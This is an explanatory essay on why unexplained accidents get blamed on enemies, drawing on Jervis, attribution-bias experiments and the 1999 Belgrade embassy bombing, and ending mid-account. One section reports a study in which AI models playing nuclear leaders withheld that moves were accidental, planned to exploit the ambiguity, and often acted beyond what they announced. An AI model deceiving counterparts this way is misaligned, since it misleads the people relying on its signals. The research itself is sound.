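# Why accidents are blamed on enemies: psychological and organizational causes

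## How an accident comes to be blamed on an enemy

When something breaks, crashes or explodes and nobody yet knows why, governments and the public often conclude that a rival did it on purpose. Sometimes they are right. In other cases the cause turns out to be a worn part, a tired operator or a faulty program, but the accusation may already have done damage. Psychologists, political scientists and intelligence analysts have explained the mistake partly by how people judge one another's acts and partly by how organizations handle incomplete reports. In 1968 the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave one of the first systematic accounts for international politics, setting out fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread each other, several of which bear directly on accidents.

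### One failure, three questions

Suppose two neighbouring states have moved troops to a disputed border. That night the control system of a large power station in one of them fails, and its capital loses power. Ministers meet within the hour and ask whether the neighbour has attacked.

They are asking what happened, who or what caused it, and whether it was deliberate. Engineers can answer the first question by working out which controller stopped, which breakers opened and how the failure spread. The cause could be a corroded relay, a bad software update, an engineer who typed the wrong value or an intruder working for the neighbour. Even if investigators find the neighbour's code in the control system, the neighbour's spies may have tripped a safety shutdown by mistake while copying files. An answer to one question does not settle the next, but frightened people easily go straight from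 a blackout during a crisis to the conclusion that the neighbour attacked.

An accident here means harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from a mechanical fault, a human mistake or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. This includes the harm done by the clumsy spies, who broke in on purpose but never meant to cut off a city's power. Technical attribution means establishing who or what caused an event, using evidence such as logs, wreckage and forensic tests. Causal attribution is a psychologist's term for an observer's explanation of why someone acted as they did. A dispositional explanation accounts for an act by the actor's character, aims or motives, as when a minister says that the neighbour is an aggressive state and wanted to hurt us. A situational explanation accounts for it by circumstances, constraints, error or chance, as when a colleague says that the neighbour's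 spies were working in haste and made an error.

People tend to explain other people's behaviour by character and their own by circumstances. According to *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), a chapter on intelligence analysts' errors from the US Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) Center for the Study of Intelligence, this is largely because people know the pressures on themselves but seldom know those on others. When Soviet and Chinese forces clashed along their border in 1969, CIA specialists on the Soviet Union thought the Chinese were being provocative, while the agency's China specialists thought the Soviets were being high-handed and the Chinese were merely reacting. Each group made allowances for the country whose circumstances it knew. This account rests on conversations with analysts rather than a study, but it suggests that people can make this error without hostility,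 simply because they don't know the other side's circumstances.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. In probability theory, the odds of sabotage after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the finding's probability under sabotage to its probability under an ordinary breakdown of the station.

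Some invented numbers show how much this ratio matters. Suppose the ministers start with a 20% chance of sabotage, or odds of one to four. Investigators then report that foreign computers had been probing the station's network. If such probing turns up at 90% of sabotaged stations and 80% of stations that simply fail, the ratio is 1.125 and the chance of sabotage rises only to about 22%. Suppose the investigators instead find a command to open the breakers, sent from outside the network, and that such a command would turn up in 50% of sabotage cases and 1% of accidents. The ratio is then 50, and the chance of sabotage rises from 20% to about 93%. This finding still would not identify the neighbour as the sender.

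In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argues that when a fact fits people's theory, they tend to overlook that it fits other theories as well (his Hypothesis 14). His example is the German attack on Norway in the Second World War, which surprised the British and the Norwegians even though both had detected German ships heading towards Norway. They had expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as a sign that they were right. But a fleet bound for the Atlantic would at first have steered the same course as an invasion fleet. Jervis thinks they should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation.

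As a remedy, Jervis proposes that people decide before events occur what evidence would count for and against their theory, so that they know what should surprise them. The ministers in the blacked-out capital have usually not done this, so almost anything the engineers bring them can look like confirmation.

### From expectation to accusation

Jervis's most general hypothesis, Hypothesis 1, is that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, so they tend to perceive what they expect. He adds, in Hypothesis 1a, that a theory influences their interpretation more strongly when the data are more ambiguous and when they hold the theory more confidently.

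Both conditions tend to hold in the first hours after an unexplained disaster in a crisis, when evidence about the cause is thinnest and confidence in the enemy's hostility is likely to be near its peak. So expectation has the most influence just when leaders are deciding what to say in public and whether to respond. Accident investigations produce better evidence later, but they produce it one component at a time, which may make it less persuasive. Jervis suggests that people absorb contrary information more easily into an existing picture when it reaches them bit by bit, because they can explain away each small piece.

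Some support for Hypothesis 1 comes from laboratory experiments. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. Viewers took longer to recognize these cards than normal ones, and at first they sometimes mistook them for normal ones. In another experiment that Jervis describes, advanced and beginning students of police administration looked at ambiguous pictures, and the advanced students saw more violence in them. Training had made violence familiar and therefore easier to see. Jervis adds that nobody can say which group saw the pictures more accurately. He thinks something similar happens to diplomats, whose profession has taught them about aggressors recognized too late, and that past international events similarly shape what leaders expect.

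An observer needs an enemy to connect an accident with before it can become an accusation. Often the enemy did do something, though not what the observer thinks. Hypothesis 7 is that governments often fail to realize that an act may convey a different message from the one they intended because it does not turn out as planned. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, while their agents on the islands kept behaving provocatively. This worsened the quarrel locally. It also made each government more suspicious of the other, because decision-makers assumed that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each government could then believe that the other was mistaking a friendly policy for a hostile one.

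In Samoa, the agents presumably meant to do what they did, even though their governments did not intend it, so it was not quite an accident. The bombing in the first eighteen months of the Second World War is a better example, which Jervis takes from a study by George Quester. Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit what they bombed. Neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither side understood the damage its own raids were doing. The people being bombed could not tell that the raids were meant to be limited.

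Such errors are hard to clear up because governments that are not hiding their intentions assume that others perceive those intentions correctly (Hypothesis 12). If the neighbour's spies trip the safety shutdown by mistake, the neighbour's officials may think it obvious that nobody would start a war this way and see no urgent need to explain.

### Accidents seen as plans

The Samoan misunderstanding also depended on the belief that a rival's government has ordered whatever its people do. More generally, according to Hypothesis 9, actors see the behaviour of others as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis attributes this to outsiders seeing only the result of another state's decision-making, not the bargaining between ministries, the misunderstandings or the subordinates who ignore orders. They therefore construct a rational purpose that would account for the result,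 even though they know that the same kind of analysis could not explain their own government's policies. Managers and trade unionists make the same mistake about each other, as do the two parties in the US House of Representatives, each of which thinks the other is more disciplined. In Jervis's view, the Soviet leadership held an extreme version of the belief and seemed to think that nothing was accidental.

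People who assume that the neighbour acts as one body rule out the most innocent explanations for what happened at the power station, such as a mistake by one of the neighbour's technicians or a spy agency that did not tell the foreign ministry what it was doing. They take any of the neighbour's code in the control system as something its leaders put there, and they assume those leaders also chose the night of the blackout.

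Jervis developed the subject at book length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which tests his ideas on events from nineteenth- and twentieth-century European history. In a passage that the Center for the Study of Intelligence quotes, he writes that most people are slow to perceive accidents, unintended consequences and coincidences, or small causes with large effects, and instead see "coordinated actions, plans and conspiracies". This goes further than Hypothesis 9's point about centralization because it covers chance as well as the other side's organization. An observer could know that a rival government is divided and still refuse to believe that a blackout in the middle of a crisis was a coincidence.

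The CIA chapter suggests why a plan is so much easier to believe in. Analysts of foreign affairs usually have a single case and cannot compare hundreds, so they judge an explanation by whether it makes a coherent story. This favors a plan over blunders, badly executed orders and standard procedures applied in the wrong circumstances, which do not make one. Evidence of such mistakes also seldom comes out until years later, when officials write their memoirs and governments open their archives. An analyst may therefore know that mistakes are common but have no document showing that one has just happened.

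People also expect a cause to resemble its effect, so a large effect seems to need a large cause. The chapter gives the example of President Kennedy's murder, after which many people could not accept that one pathetic man had altered world history. A corroded relay can likewise seem too small a cause for a city losing power. Londoners made a different kind of mistake during the war, when they worked out theories of where German bombs would fall and used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter. An examination after the war found the clusters of hits close to what chance would produce. Londoners were right that the Germans intended to bomb them but wrong about the pattern, which shows that an enemy's intent to cause damage does not make every detail of it intentional.

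### Why the plan looks hostile

Two more hypotheses explain why a supposed plan is taken for an attack. Hypothesis 8 is that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis notes that the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War. He gives several reasons for the tendency. Some parts of any bureaucracy regard suspicion of foreigners as their job. Officials also often feel that it is safer to assume the worst when in doubt, and Jervis concedes that correcting the tendency would not always help them, since mistaken trust may do more harm than mistaken fear. Finally, people who do not think of themselves as a threat find it hard to believe that others fear them, so they see a rival's defensive measures as aggressive.

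According to Hypothesis 11, we tend to credit our own policy when another state does what we want, and to blame forces inside that state when it does something we dislike. If its act injures or threatens us, we are apt to believe that injury was the purpose. We infer the aim from the effect, reasoning that because we lost our power supply, they wanted us to lose it. The Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that people know best the effects on themselves, so they may never notice that a decision had another aim and hurt them only incidentally. It also concedes that the inference will often be accurate, since people who do harm often mean to.

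Jervis returned to this twenty years later in *War and Misperception* (1988). When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, he writes, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives, and seldom that they misread its situation. If a neighbour's spies blacked out the capital through incompetence, ministers would be likely to conclude that the neighbour is more aggressive than they had thought, when the useful lesson is that it controls its spies badly and may do the same again without wanting to. Deterrence might work against an aggressive neighbour, but it does little about incompetence, and a threat may provoke the hostility that the ministers had imagined. Jervis adds that scholars share this habit, and he thought it worth investigating whether errors about situations are actually more common.

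### Fitting facts to a theory is not always a mistake

Jervis argues that nobody can interpret facts, or even identify them, without some theory, so he rejects the advice that the ministers should clear their minds and look only at the facts. A scientist who abandoned a well-supported theory at every odd result would make no progress. "Too little rigidity can be as bad as too much," he writes. Anyone with good grounds to think a neighbour aggressive is being logical in suspecting its moves. Governments also have reason to discount reassuring evidence, because the other side may be trying to deceive them.

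Being right about an enemy does not prove that one reasoned well. Jervis's example is Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler when Neville Chamberlain was wrong. According to Jervis, Churchill handled the evidence in much the same way as Chamberlain. Both fitted each ambiguous item into what they already believed, and Churchill did not examine each Nazi action to see whether the appeasers' explanation accounted for it better than his own. Jervis adds in a footnote that, to the extent that fear of war influenced how the appeasers saw Hitler's intentions, their reasoning had an emotional element that their opponents' reasoning lacked.

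So a government that suspects its enemy after an explosion is not necessarily irrational, even if the enemy turns out to be innocent. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, it may simply have started from high odds. But it is a mistake to count the same belief twice, whatever the starting odds. The ministers do this when they read the blackout as an attack because they think the neighbour is hostile, then cite the blackout a month later as proof of that hostility. Jervis warns that many events give less independent support to an image than decision-makers realize, because the image had already shaped how they read the event. He also thinks that officials and scholars err more often by clinging to the established view than by giving it up too readily.

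### How strong the evidence is

Jervis supports most of these claims with historical examples. He did not count how often governments wrongly blamed a rival for unexplained events. Hypothesis 8 rests on his impression that there "seem to be more cases" of leaders wrongly fearing a major hostile act than of leaders lulled by an aggressor. The experiments he cites tested individuals looking at cards and pictures, and he himself criticizes other writers for forgetting that states are not individuals and that one can apply psychology to organizations only with great care. Most of the hypotheses are also about how governments read intentions in general. Applying them to a failed machine is a natural extension, given what he wrote about accidents in 1976, but the 1968 cases do not test it.

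It would be hard to count how often accidents are blamed on enemies. The political scientist Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) examines the problems of identifying misperceptions and judging their effects, and Jervis discussed several of them in 1988. A state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open. If a minister thought an attack probable and the cause turns out to be a faulty relay, his estimate may still have been reasonable, because improbable things sometimes happen. Only a large number of similar judgments would show whether his estimates were any good. Historians and political scientists also tend to study conflict more than peaceful dealings, which is a particular problem for counting accidents. They will write about a blackout that led to a false accusation and a border war, but probably not about one that engineers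 traced to a relay within hours, without anyone blaming the neighbouring state.

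## Experiments on reading accidental acts as deliberate

Psychologists have tested whether people take an accident for a deliberate act, which the earlier experiments with cards and pictures that Jervis cited did not do. They usually describe an act that could be either and ask people which it was. In 2026 a researcher in London put AI models in a similar position by making them play a nuclear crisis game in which some moves were accidents.

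### Intention first, correction later

In *It's no accident* (2008), Evelyn Rosset concluded from three studies that adults have an implicit bias to infer intention in all behaviour. She gave people short sentences describing acts and asked whether each act was deliberate or accidental. An invented example is "The man knocked over the lamp", which could describe either. People who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts deliberate than people who could take their time.

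Rosset explained this by proposing that people automatically take an act as intended when they hear about it. A slower process can then correct this assumption, for instance by recalling that people mostly knock lamps over by accident, but it needs time and attention. On this account, hurrying stops people from correcting the assumption rather than making them more suspicious. Psychologists call this proposed tendency to assume intent the intentionality bias.

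In another of the studies, one group judged whether 12 sentences described intentional or unintentional acts, while a control group judged whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. The first group remembered more of the unintentional sentences than the control group did. People tend to remember what they have worked on, so this fits the two-step account if calling something an accident takes extra mental work. But accidents may also stand out to people sorting acts by intention. According to Shortcogs, a website on cognitive biases, Laurent Bègue, Rosset and colleagues found in 2010 that people who have drunk alcohol also see too much intention in ambiguous acts, as one would expect if alcohol weakens the correction.

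If Rosset is right, the ministers in the blacked-out capital could mistake an accident for a deliberate act even without prior hostility towards the neighbour, and they would be prone to make the same mistake about an ally. However, her participants already knew who had acted and only had to judge whether the person meant it, whereas after a blackout nobody knows at first whether anyone acted.

### Tests that went the other way

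Four years later, Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow compared fast and slow answers again in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (2012). People in a hurry were no more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones.

The finding about response times is probably stronger evidence against the two-step account, because a single experiment can miss a real effect of hurrying, especially a small one. If people judged an act accidental only by overriding an earlier judgment that it was deliberate, they should usually take longer to do so, but in this experiment they were quicker. A defender of the account could answer that some accidents, such as tripping on a kerb, are so easy to recognize that people need almost no correction. If so, the bias does little to stop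 people from recognizing those accidents.

Strickland, Fisher and colleagues, in *Syntax and intentionality* (2014), did find an effect of hurrying, but it depended on grammar. In a sentence such as "Anna bumped into Tom", Anna is the grammatical subject and Tom the object. People who answered quickly were more likely than people who had time to reflect to say that the subject acted intentionally, and less likely to say that the object did. People in a hurry seem to rely on a rule of thumb from language, that the subject of a sentence is the one who meant it to happen. A general habit of seeing intention everywhere should have raised both judgments. If this carries over to politics, a minister who hears "the neighbour has blacked out the capital" would be readier to see a deliberate act than one who hears "the capital has lost power", even though the engineers know equally little about the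 cause in both cases.

People's judgments of intention also depend on whether the result was bad. In a well-known type of experiment, someone acts for one purpose while foreseeing a side effect. People judge bad side effects more intentional than good ones, even though the actor was not aiming at either. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, describe two explanations. The standard one is that right and wrong influence the ordinary concept of intention itself. The competing one is that participants call the side effect intentional because they want to condemn the actor and that answer lets them do so. Sytsma and colleagues are not convinced by a 2021 study that claimed to make the effect disappear. A foreseen side effect is not quite an accident, so these experiments don't show how people judge a corroded relay. They are closer to the case of the neighbour's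 spies, if the spies knew they might trip the safety shutdown and went ahead anyway. Many people in the capital would then probably say the spies did it on purpose, whichever explanation is correct.

As Rosset proposed, hurried people sometimes call ambiguous acts deliberate more readily, at least when the actor is the subject of the sentence describing the act. The broader claim that everyone at first assumes every act is intended is much less well supported.

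### Seeing an agent where there is none

A different theory applies to the earlier stage, when nobody knows whether anyone acted. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett, who were both trying to explain religion, suggested that people are too ready to detect agents (beings that act for a purpose) behind noises, movements and patterns. This tendency is called hyperactive agency detection. The argument for it is evolutionary and depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

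Suppose one in fifty rustles in the long grass comes from a predator. An animal loses one unit of effort by running away and the equivalent of 200 by staying put when there is a predator. If it always stays put, it loses an average of four units per rustle, compared with one if it always runs. Running is therefore better, even though 49 of 50 alarms are false, and natural selection should favour animals that startle easily.

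This argument shows that an animal can benefit from running, but not that it benefits from believing in the predator, since it could run while "thinking" that the noise was probably the wind. The balance of risks also changes when the reaction can do serious harm. Fleeing from a rustle takes little effort, but a government that retaliates for a relay failure may start a war. Direct laboratory tests have so far given the theory only weak support, so it is best treated as a plausible but unestablished explanation of where suspicion comes from and why it leads to false accusations.

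### Children who expect hostility

Someone can see an act as deliberate without seeing it as hostile. The American psychologist Kenneth Dodge has studied children's tendency to assume that other children mean harm when their intentions are unclear, which he calls hostile attributional bias.

In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (2015), Dodge, Malone and colleagues followed 1,299 children from 12 cultural groups in nine countries for four years, starting when the children were about eight. In the third year, interviewers asked each child to imagine ten provocations. In one, the child is walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps them from behind into a puddle. The child then said whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, and chose whether to avoid a confrontation, deal with the problem sensibly or hit back.

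The children saw hostile intent in 38.5% of the episodes and called most of them accidents. This fits poorly with a strong tendency to see intention everywhere, although the interviews did not test snap judgments. The rate varied by group, from 16.8% in Jinan, China, to 54.4% in Zarqa, Jordan. Dodge and colleagues think that children learn these habits from the people around them and that the habits probably grow out of local conditions such as poverty, political conflict and real threats from outsiders. If so, some of the children may have had reason to expect hostility.

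Children said they would retaliate 19.6% of the time when they saw hostile intent and 3.7% of the time when they saw an accident. Dodge and colleagues present this as a fivefold difference within the same child, but that probably overstates the within-child effect. Weighted by how often the children gave each reading, the two percentages average 9.8%, the overall rate of retaliation. The percentages therefore seem to pool all the children's answers, and part of the gap may come from some children being both more suspicious and more aggressive than others. The statistical model of changes within each child gave a smaller effect, in which seeing hostility multiplied the odds of retaliation by 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.96). The link held in all 12 groups.

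Children who made more hostile readings also described themselves as more aggressive later, even after allowing for how aggressive they had been the year before. In the same test, the link with their mothers' ratings was not statistically significant. The influence also seemed to run the other way, since children who were more aggressive in the second year saw more hostility in the third. Dodge and colleagues think it runs in both directions. A child who hits others will sometimes meet real hostility in return, and so have more reason to expect it.

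There are exceptions. Children in Manila had the second-lowest rate of hostile readings but a high rate of aggression. Children in Kisumu, Kenya, saw hostility about as often as average but were the most likely to say they would retaliate. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* found no more hostile attribution in children who had conduct problems without callous-unemotional traits than in typically developing children.

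These findings are correlational, as Dodge and colleagues stress. The best reason to think hostile readings cause some of the aggression comes from attempts to change those readings. One earlier programme taught African American children to be slower to assume hostile intent, and they became less aggressive.

Research on younger children offers some support for an idea like Rosset's, though on a different timescale. In a Brazilian study, *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds attributed hostile intent, but those who did were no more aggressive at six or seven than the others. Nearly all small children may begin by assuming hostility, and most may grow out of it. Alternatively, the interviewers may have suggested hostility to the children by asking whether the character was mean.

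In both studies, children judged other children in imagined scenes. Dodge and colleagues hypothesize that groups in conflict might misjudge each other in the same way, but they did not test this.

### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Nobody can start a real nuclear crisis to see how leaders would react to an accident, so Kenneth Payne of King's College London used AI models as the leaders in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the heads of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear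 attack on the other side's capital and cities.

To simulate misunderstood orders, unauthorized acts and technical failures, the program sometimes replaced a model's move with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. There was a 5% to 15% chance of this whenever a model chose an option at the level of nuclear threats or above, and the chance was highest when the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was an accident, and its opponent saw just the more aggressive move.

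Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Two of these accidents turned GPT-5.2's moves into all-out nuclear war. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen smaller strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

None of the models told an opponent that a move was unintended, although they could have and their instructions prompted them to consider it. Several saw an advantage in not saying so. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to keep territory it had won. Payne says the models may have judged ambiguity useful or may have been poor at this kind of communication.

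Their opponents took the accidents as aggression. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias with low reliability of immediate signaling". After another, Gemini concluded that Claude was "willing to shatter international norms to avoid the appearance of weakness". Payne calls this a textbook example of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour too much by their character.

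### Did the models make an error?

The hostile reading was false in these cases, but it may still have been reasonable. An opponent who sees the other side go beyond what it announced has to judge how often such moves are accidents rather than deception. Payne's figures allow a rough estimate, which varies with who made the move.

Claude often deliberately went further than it had announced, which is also what an accident would have made it do. In the middle part of Payne's scale, which includes nuclear demonstrations and limited nuclear strikes, its actions went beyond its announcements 70% of the time. If all of these were deliberate and each move also had a 10% chance of an accident, an accident would push Claude past an honest announcement on about 3% of its moves (10% of the remaining 30%). An opponent who saw Claude exceed its announcement and assumed deception would then be right about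 96% of the time. Payne does not say whether his 70% already includes accidents. But even with the highest accident rate, and with the 60% he gives for Claude's moves higher up the scale, the opponent would be right almost 90% of the time.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, went beyond its announcements on only 9.9% of its turns. If that rate also held for its nuclear moves, and accidents again had a 10% chance, nearly half of the moves that exceeded an announcement would have been accidents, and an opponent who never considered an accident would have been making a serious mistake. But both examples Payne quotes are judgments of Claude, whose opponents had the most reason to suspect deception at these levels. Gemini was probably wrong to read Claude's latest move as deliberate, but it was probably right to distrust Claude, because it also based its verdict on Claude having gone beyond its stated intentions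 in four of the last five turns. Even if every turn carried a 15% risk of an accident, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about once in 450 times.

The design of the game also pushed the models towards suspicion. Their briefings described the opponent in hostile terms before the first move. One called the rival leader "erratic", with a dangerously high tolerance for risk, and the other described an imperialist power whose leader could be dangerous when challenged. The game also reminded each model of past occasions when its opponent had done dramatically more than it announced, under a heading that called them deceptions. An accident looked the same to the other side, so the game could presumably list it as a deception too.

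The models did not always choose the more hostile explanation. In one game, Claude deliberately went further than it had announced, but GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and thought Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 lost the game decisively.

So Payne's label claims more than his evidence supports. The models had no information about their opponents' circumstances, because the opponents withheld it. Like the CIA's country specialists in 1969, each side could make allowances only for what it knew. Payne also gives two examples and does not count how many of the 46 accidents opponents read in this way. One can still fault the models he quotes for not mentioning that the move might have been an accident. They could have put the chance at 5% or 10% and asked the other side. A better test would send some opponents a message that the move was unintended,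 and compare opponents' responses to accidental and deliberate moves of the same size.

The results may not hold for other models. Payne warned that newer versions would soon supersede the three he tested, and they have. His 21 games are also too few to establish all of the patterns firmly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again, so a quotation from a single game is a poor guide to the model's usual conclusions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English and examines whether other languages would make models more restrained.

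Later simulations have mostly studied questions other than accidents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to addressing disclosure, because its AI agents can reassure one another over a public channel. But the agents can only attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as one attacks, so the others never have to decide whether the attack was a mistake.

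## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, six weeks into NATO's air campaign to stop Serbian forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured at least 20 embassy staff. President Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake the next day. The United States told China it was an accident, an explanation that none of Payne's AI models gave an opponent, but few people in China seem to have believed it.

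### How the embassy became a target

In June the American diplomat Thomas Pickering went to Beijing to present the results of an official investigation. According to the text of his presentation, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. The headquarters stood about 300 metres from the embassy.

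CIA officers had the directorate's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a satellite-guided bomb needs exact coordinates, and none of the three maps they consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated its location from three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, assuming that the house numbers there lined up with those on the parallel streets. The numbers did not line up, and the lines led to the embassy, which was on a small side street.

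Soldiers use this method to find their rough position in the field. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress in July 1999 that nobody should use it to aim bombs (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located it. The estimate came to be treated as fact, and the file that went to the military contained no warning that the location was uncertain.

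American forces had a safeguard against such errors, a "no-hit list" of embassies, hospitals and other buildings they must not attack. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and the list, like every other military and intelligence database that included the embassy, still gave its old address some four miles away. Pickering admitted that these databases were not independent and had all repeated the same outdated entry, so comparing them could not expose the mistake. The new address was in the phone book, and American diplomats had visited the building, but nobody reviewing the target asked them. Tenet said the entry was out of date because the databases existed to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid, and because staff saw updating them as unrewarding work, which managers cut first when money was short.

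One intelligence officer almost stopped the strike after coming across the proposal by chance. Like the others involved, he did not know that the marked building was an embassy, but he remembered reading some years before that the directorate was a block away from it. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he came back on the afternoon of 7 May, he discovered that the building was on that night's target list. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was on its way. Officers in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

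The building was the only target the CIA picked in the entire campaign, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). Tenet also testified that the agency had no written procedures for choosing targets and had never before put together a target file entirely by itself. People doing an unfamiliar job without instructions are more likely to get it wrong, so what looks like a remarkable coincidence to anyone who suspects a plot fits an accident at least as well.

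### Why so few people in China believed it

The UN Security Council met at China's request about ten hours after the strike. The Chinese representative read a government statement that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy (United Nations, *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack*, 1999). In Beijing, thousands of students besieged the American embassy for four days.

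Pickering's presentation did not change the government's position. In *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave five reasons for rejecting it. The ministry argued that the Americans could not have failed to know where the embassy was, and that everything suggested they knew the location of all the foreign missions in Belgrade. It said that looking for a bombing target with a method meant for soldiers in the field was not logical. It also said that the Americans updated their databases often and kept targets and protected buildings on separate lists, and that it was inconceivable that their reviews had missed the errors. China later accepted $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building, but still rejected the American explanation.

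All five reasons are about American competence. They amount to the claim that so capable a state could not have made so simple a mistake, and none is direct evidence that somebody chose to hit the embassy. It is true that some Americans, including some who worked for the CIA, knew where the embassy was. But the ministry's argument depends on the people who chose the target knowing whatever other American officials knew. In Jervis's view, people wrongly expect this kind of coordination from foreign governments.

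The Chinese public reasoned in much the same way. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao surveyed 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities in August and September 1999, after Pickering's visit. In *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* (2002), Zhao reports that 75.1% agreed that the bombing was a deliberate act of the US government, and 77.8% that it was a deliberate act of NATO or the US military. Only 3.8% agreed that it was a technical error. In interviews, Zhao found that the students believed the bombing was deliberate primarily because of their faith in American military technology.

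Many students argued that the Americans must have meant to hit the embassy because five bombs struck it. They were right that a single stray bomb could not explain the damage. But if the bombs worked properly, all five would hit the embassy whether or not the officers who supplied the coordinates knew what the building was. The five hits are therefore strong evidence that the bombs did not malfunction, but almost no evidence that the officers knew they were targeting the embassy. The students seem to have assumed that an organization with such accurate weapons must keep equally accurate records.

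The first American explanation came on 10 May, when the US defense secretary, William Cohen, blamed an outdated map. Many students replied that the site had been open ground four years earlier, so a map that old would not have shown a building to attack. Pickering later explained that the US government's map dated from 1997 and did show a building on the site, but did not identify it. He also conceded that a map error was not the whole cause and that early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". The students could not easily tell whether the American story was changing because the government was still finding out what had gone wrong or because it was making the story up.

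The bombing could look like an insult even if it was an accident, and an admission of carelessness did little to excuse it for people who saw it that way. Many students reasoned that if the United States took China seriously, it would have marked the Chinese embassy on its maps before dropping any bombs, and 70.7% agreed that the embassy was attacked because China was not strong enough. One student said he did not care whether the bombing was intentional, because China's was the only embassy in Belgrade that had been hit.

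### Was it history or the moment?

In *Tears of Rage* (2001), the political scientist Peter Gries studied what people wrote to *Guangming Daily*, the newspaper that had employed two of the dead journalists. Some Western commentators blamed the protests on the state media's initial failure to report Clinton's apologies. Gries concluded that the anger was genuine and mostly not due to ignorance of the apologies. His book *China's New Nationalism* describes how many Chinese people saw the bombing as the latest in a long series of Western aggressions. Gries told the BBC in 2019 that one could understand the anger only in the context of people "being socialised to resent the West" (University of Manchester, *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*, 2019).

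Zhao agreed that the anger was genuine but doubted that it showed a lasting hostility. He noted that Gries's writers were volunteers and might not represent other people. Zhao himself asked a random sample of students how familiar they were with five grievances that Chinese nationalists cited against the United States in the 1990s, such as American opposition to Beijing's bid for the 2000 Olympics. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.02) with the belief that the US government had bombed the embassy on purpose, and frequent use of Chinese media had a modest one (0.21). The students also ranked opposing international hegemony last among eight goals for their country, well behind economic development.

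These figures make it unlikely that the nationalist writing of the 1990s persuaded students who would otherwise have believed the bombing was an accident. They are weaker evidence against what Gries told the BBC. If all Chinese students grow up with the same history of foreign humiliation, it could influence all of them without explaining why some were more suspicious than others. Zhao's correlations measure only differences between students, and few students doubted that the bombing was deliberate, which left only a small group to compare with the rest.

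Specialists were less unanimous. Of 28 Chinese security experts in a 2002 survey, 16 thought the bombing was intentional, and 14 of those 16 did not suspect Clinton of involvement. Apparently they could imagine one part of the US government acting without another's knowledge, but they used this to explain a plot rather than a mistake. Pickering had tried to rule out such a plot by "rogue elements", arguing that the errors occurred in three separate areas and that some went back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war.

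### The report of a deliberate strike

In October 1999 some European journalists concluded, as the Chinese government had, that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately. The Observer (1999), a British Sunday newspaper working with the Danish daily *Politiken*, reported that NATO did so after discovering that the embassy was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. Senior military and intelligence sources said that NATO had taken the embassy off its list of prohibited targets. Three more NATO officers, whom the newspaper did not name, said they had known about the relay since April. They were a flight controller in Naples, an intelligence officer in Macedonia and a senior officer in Brussels.

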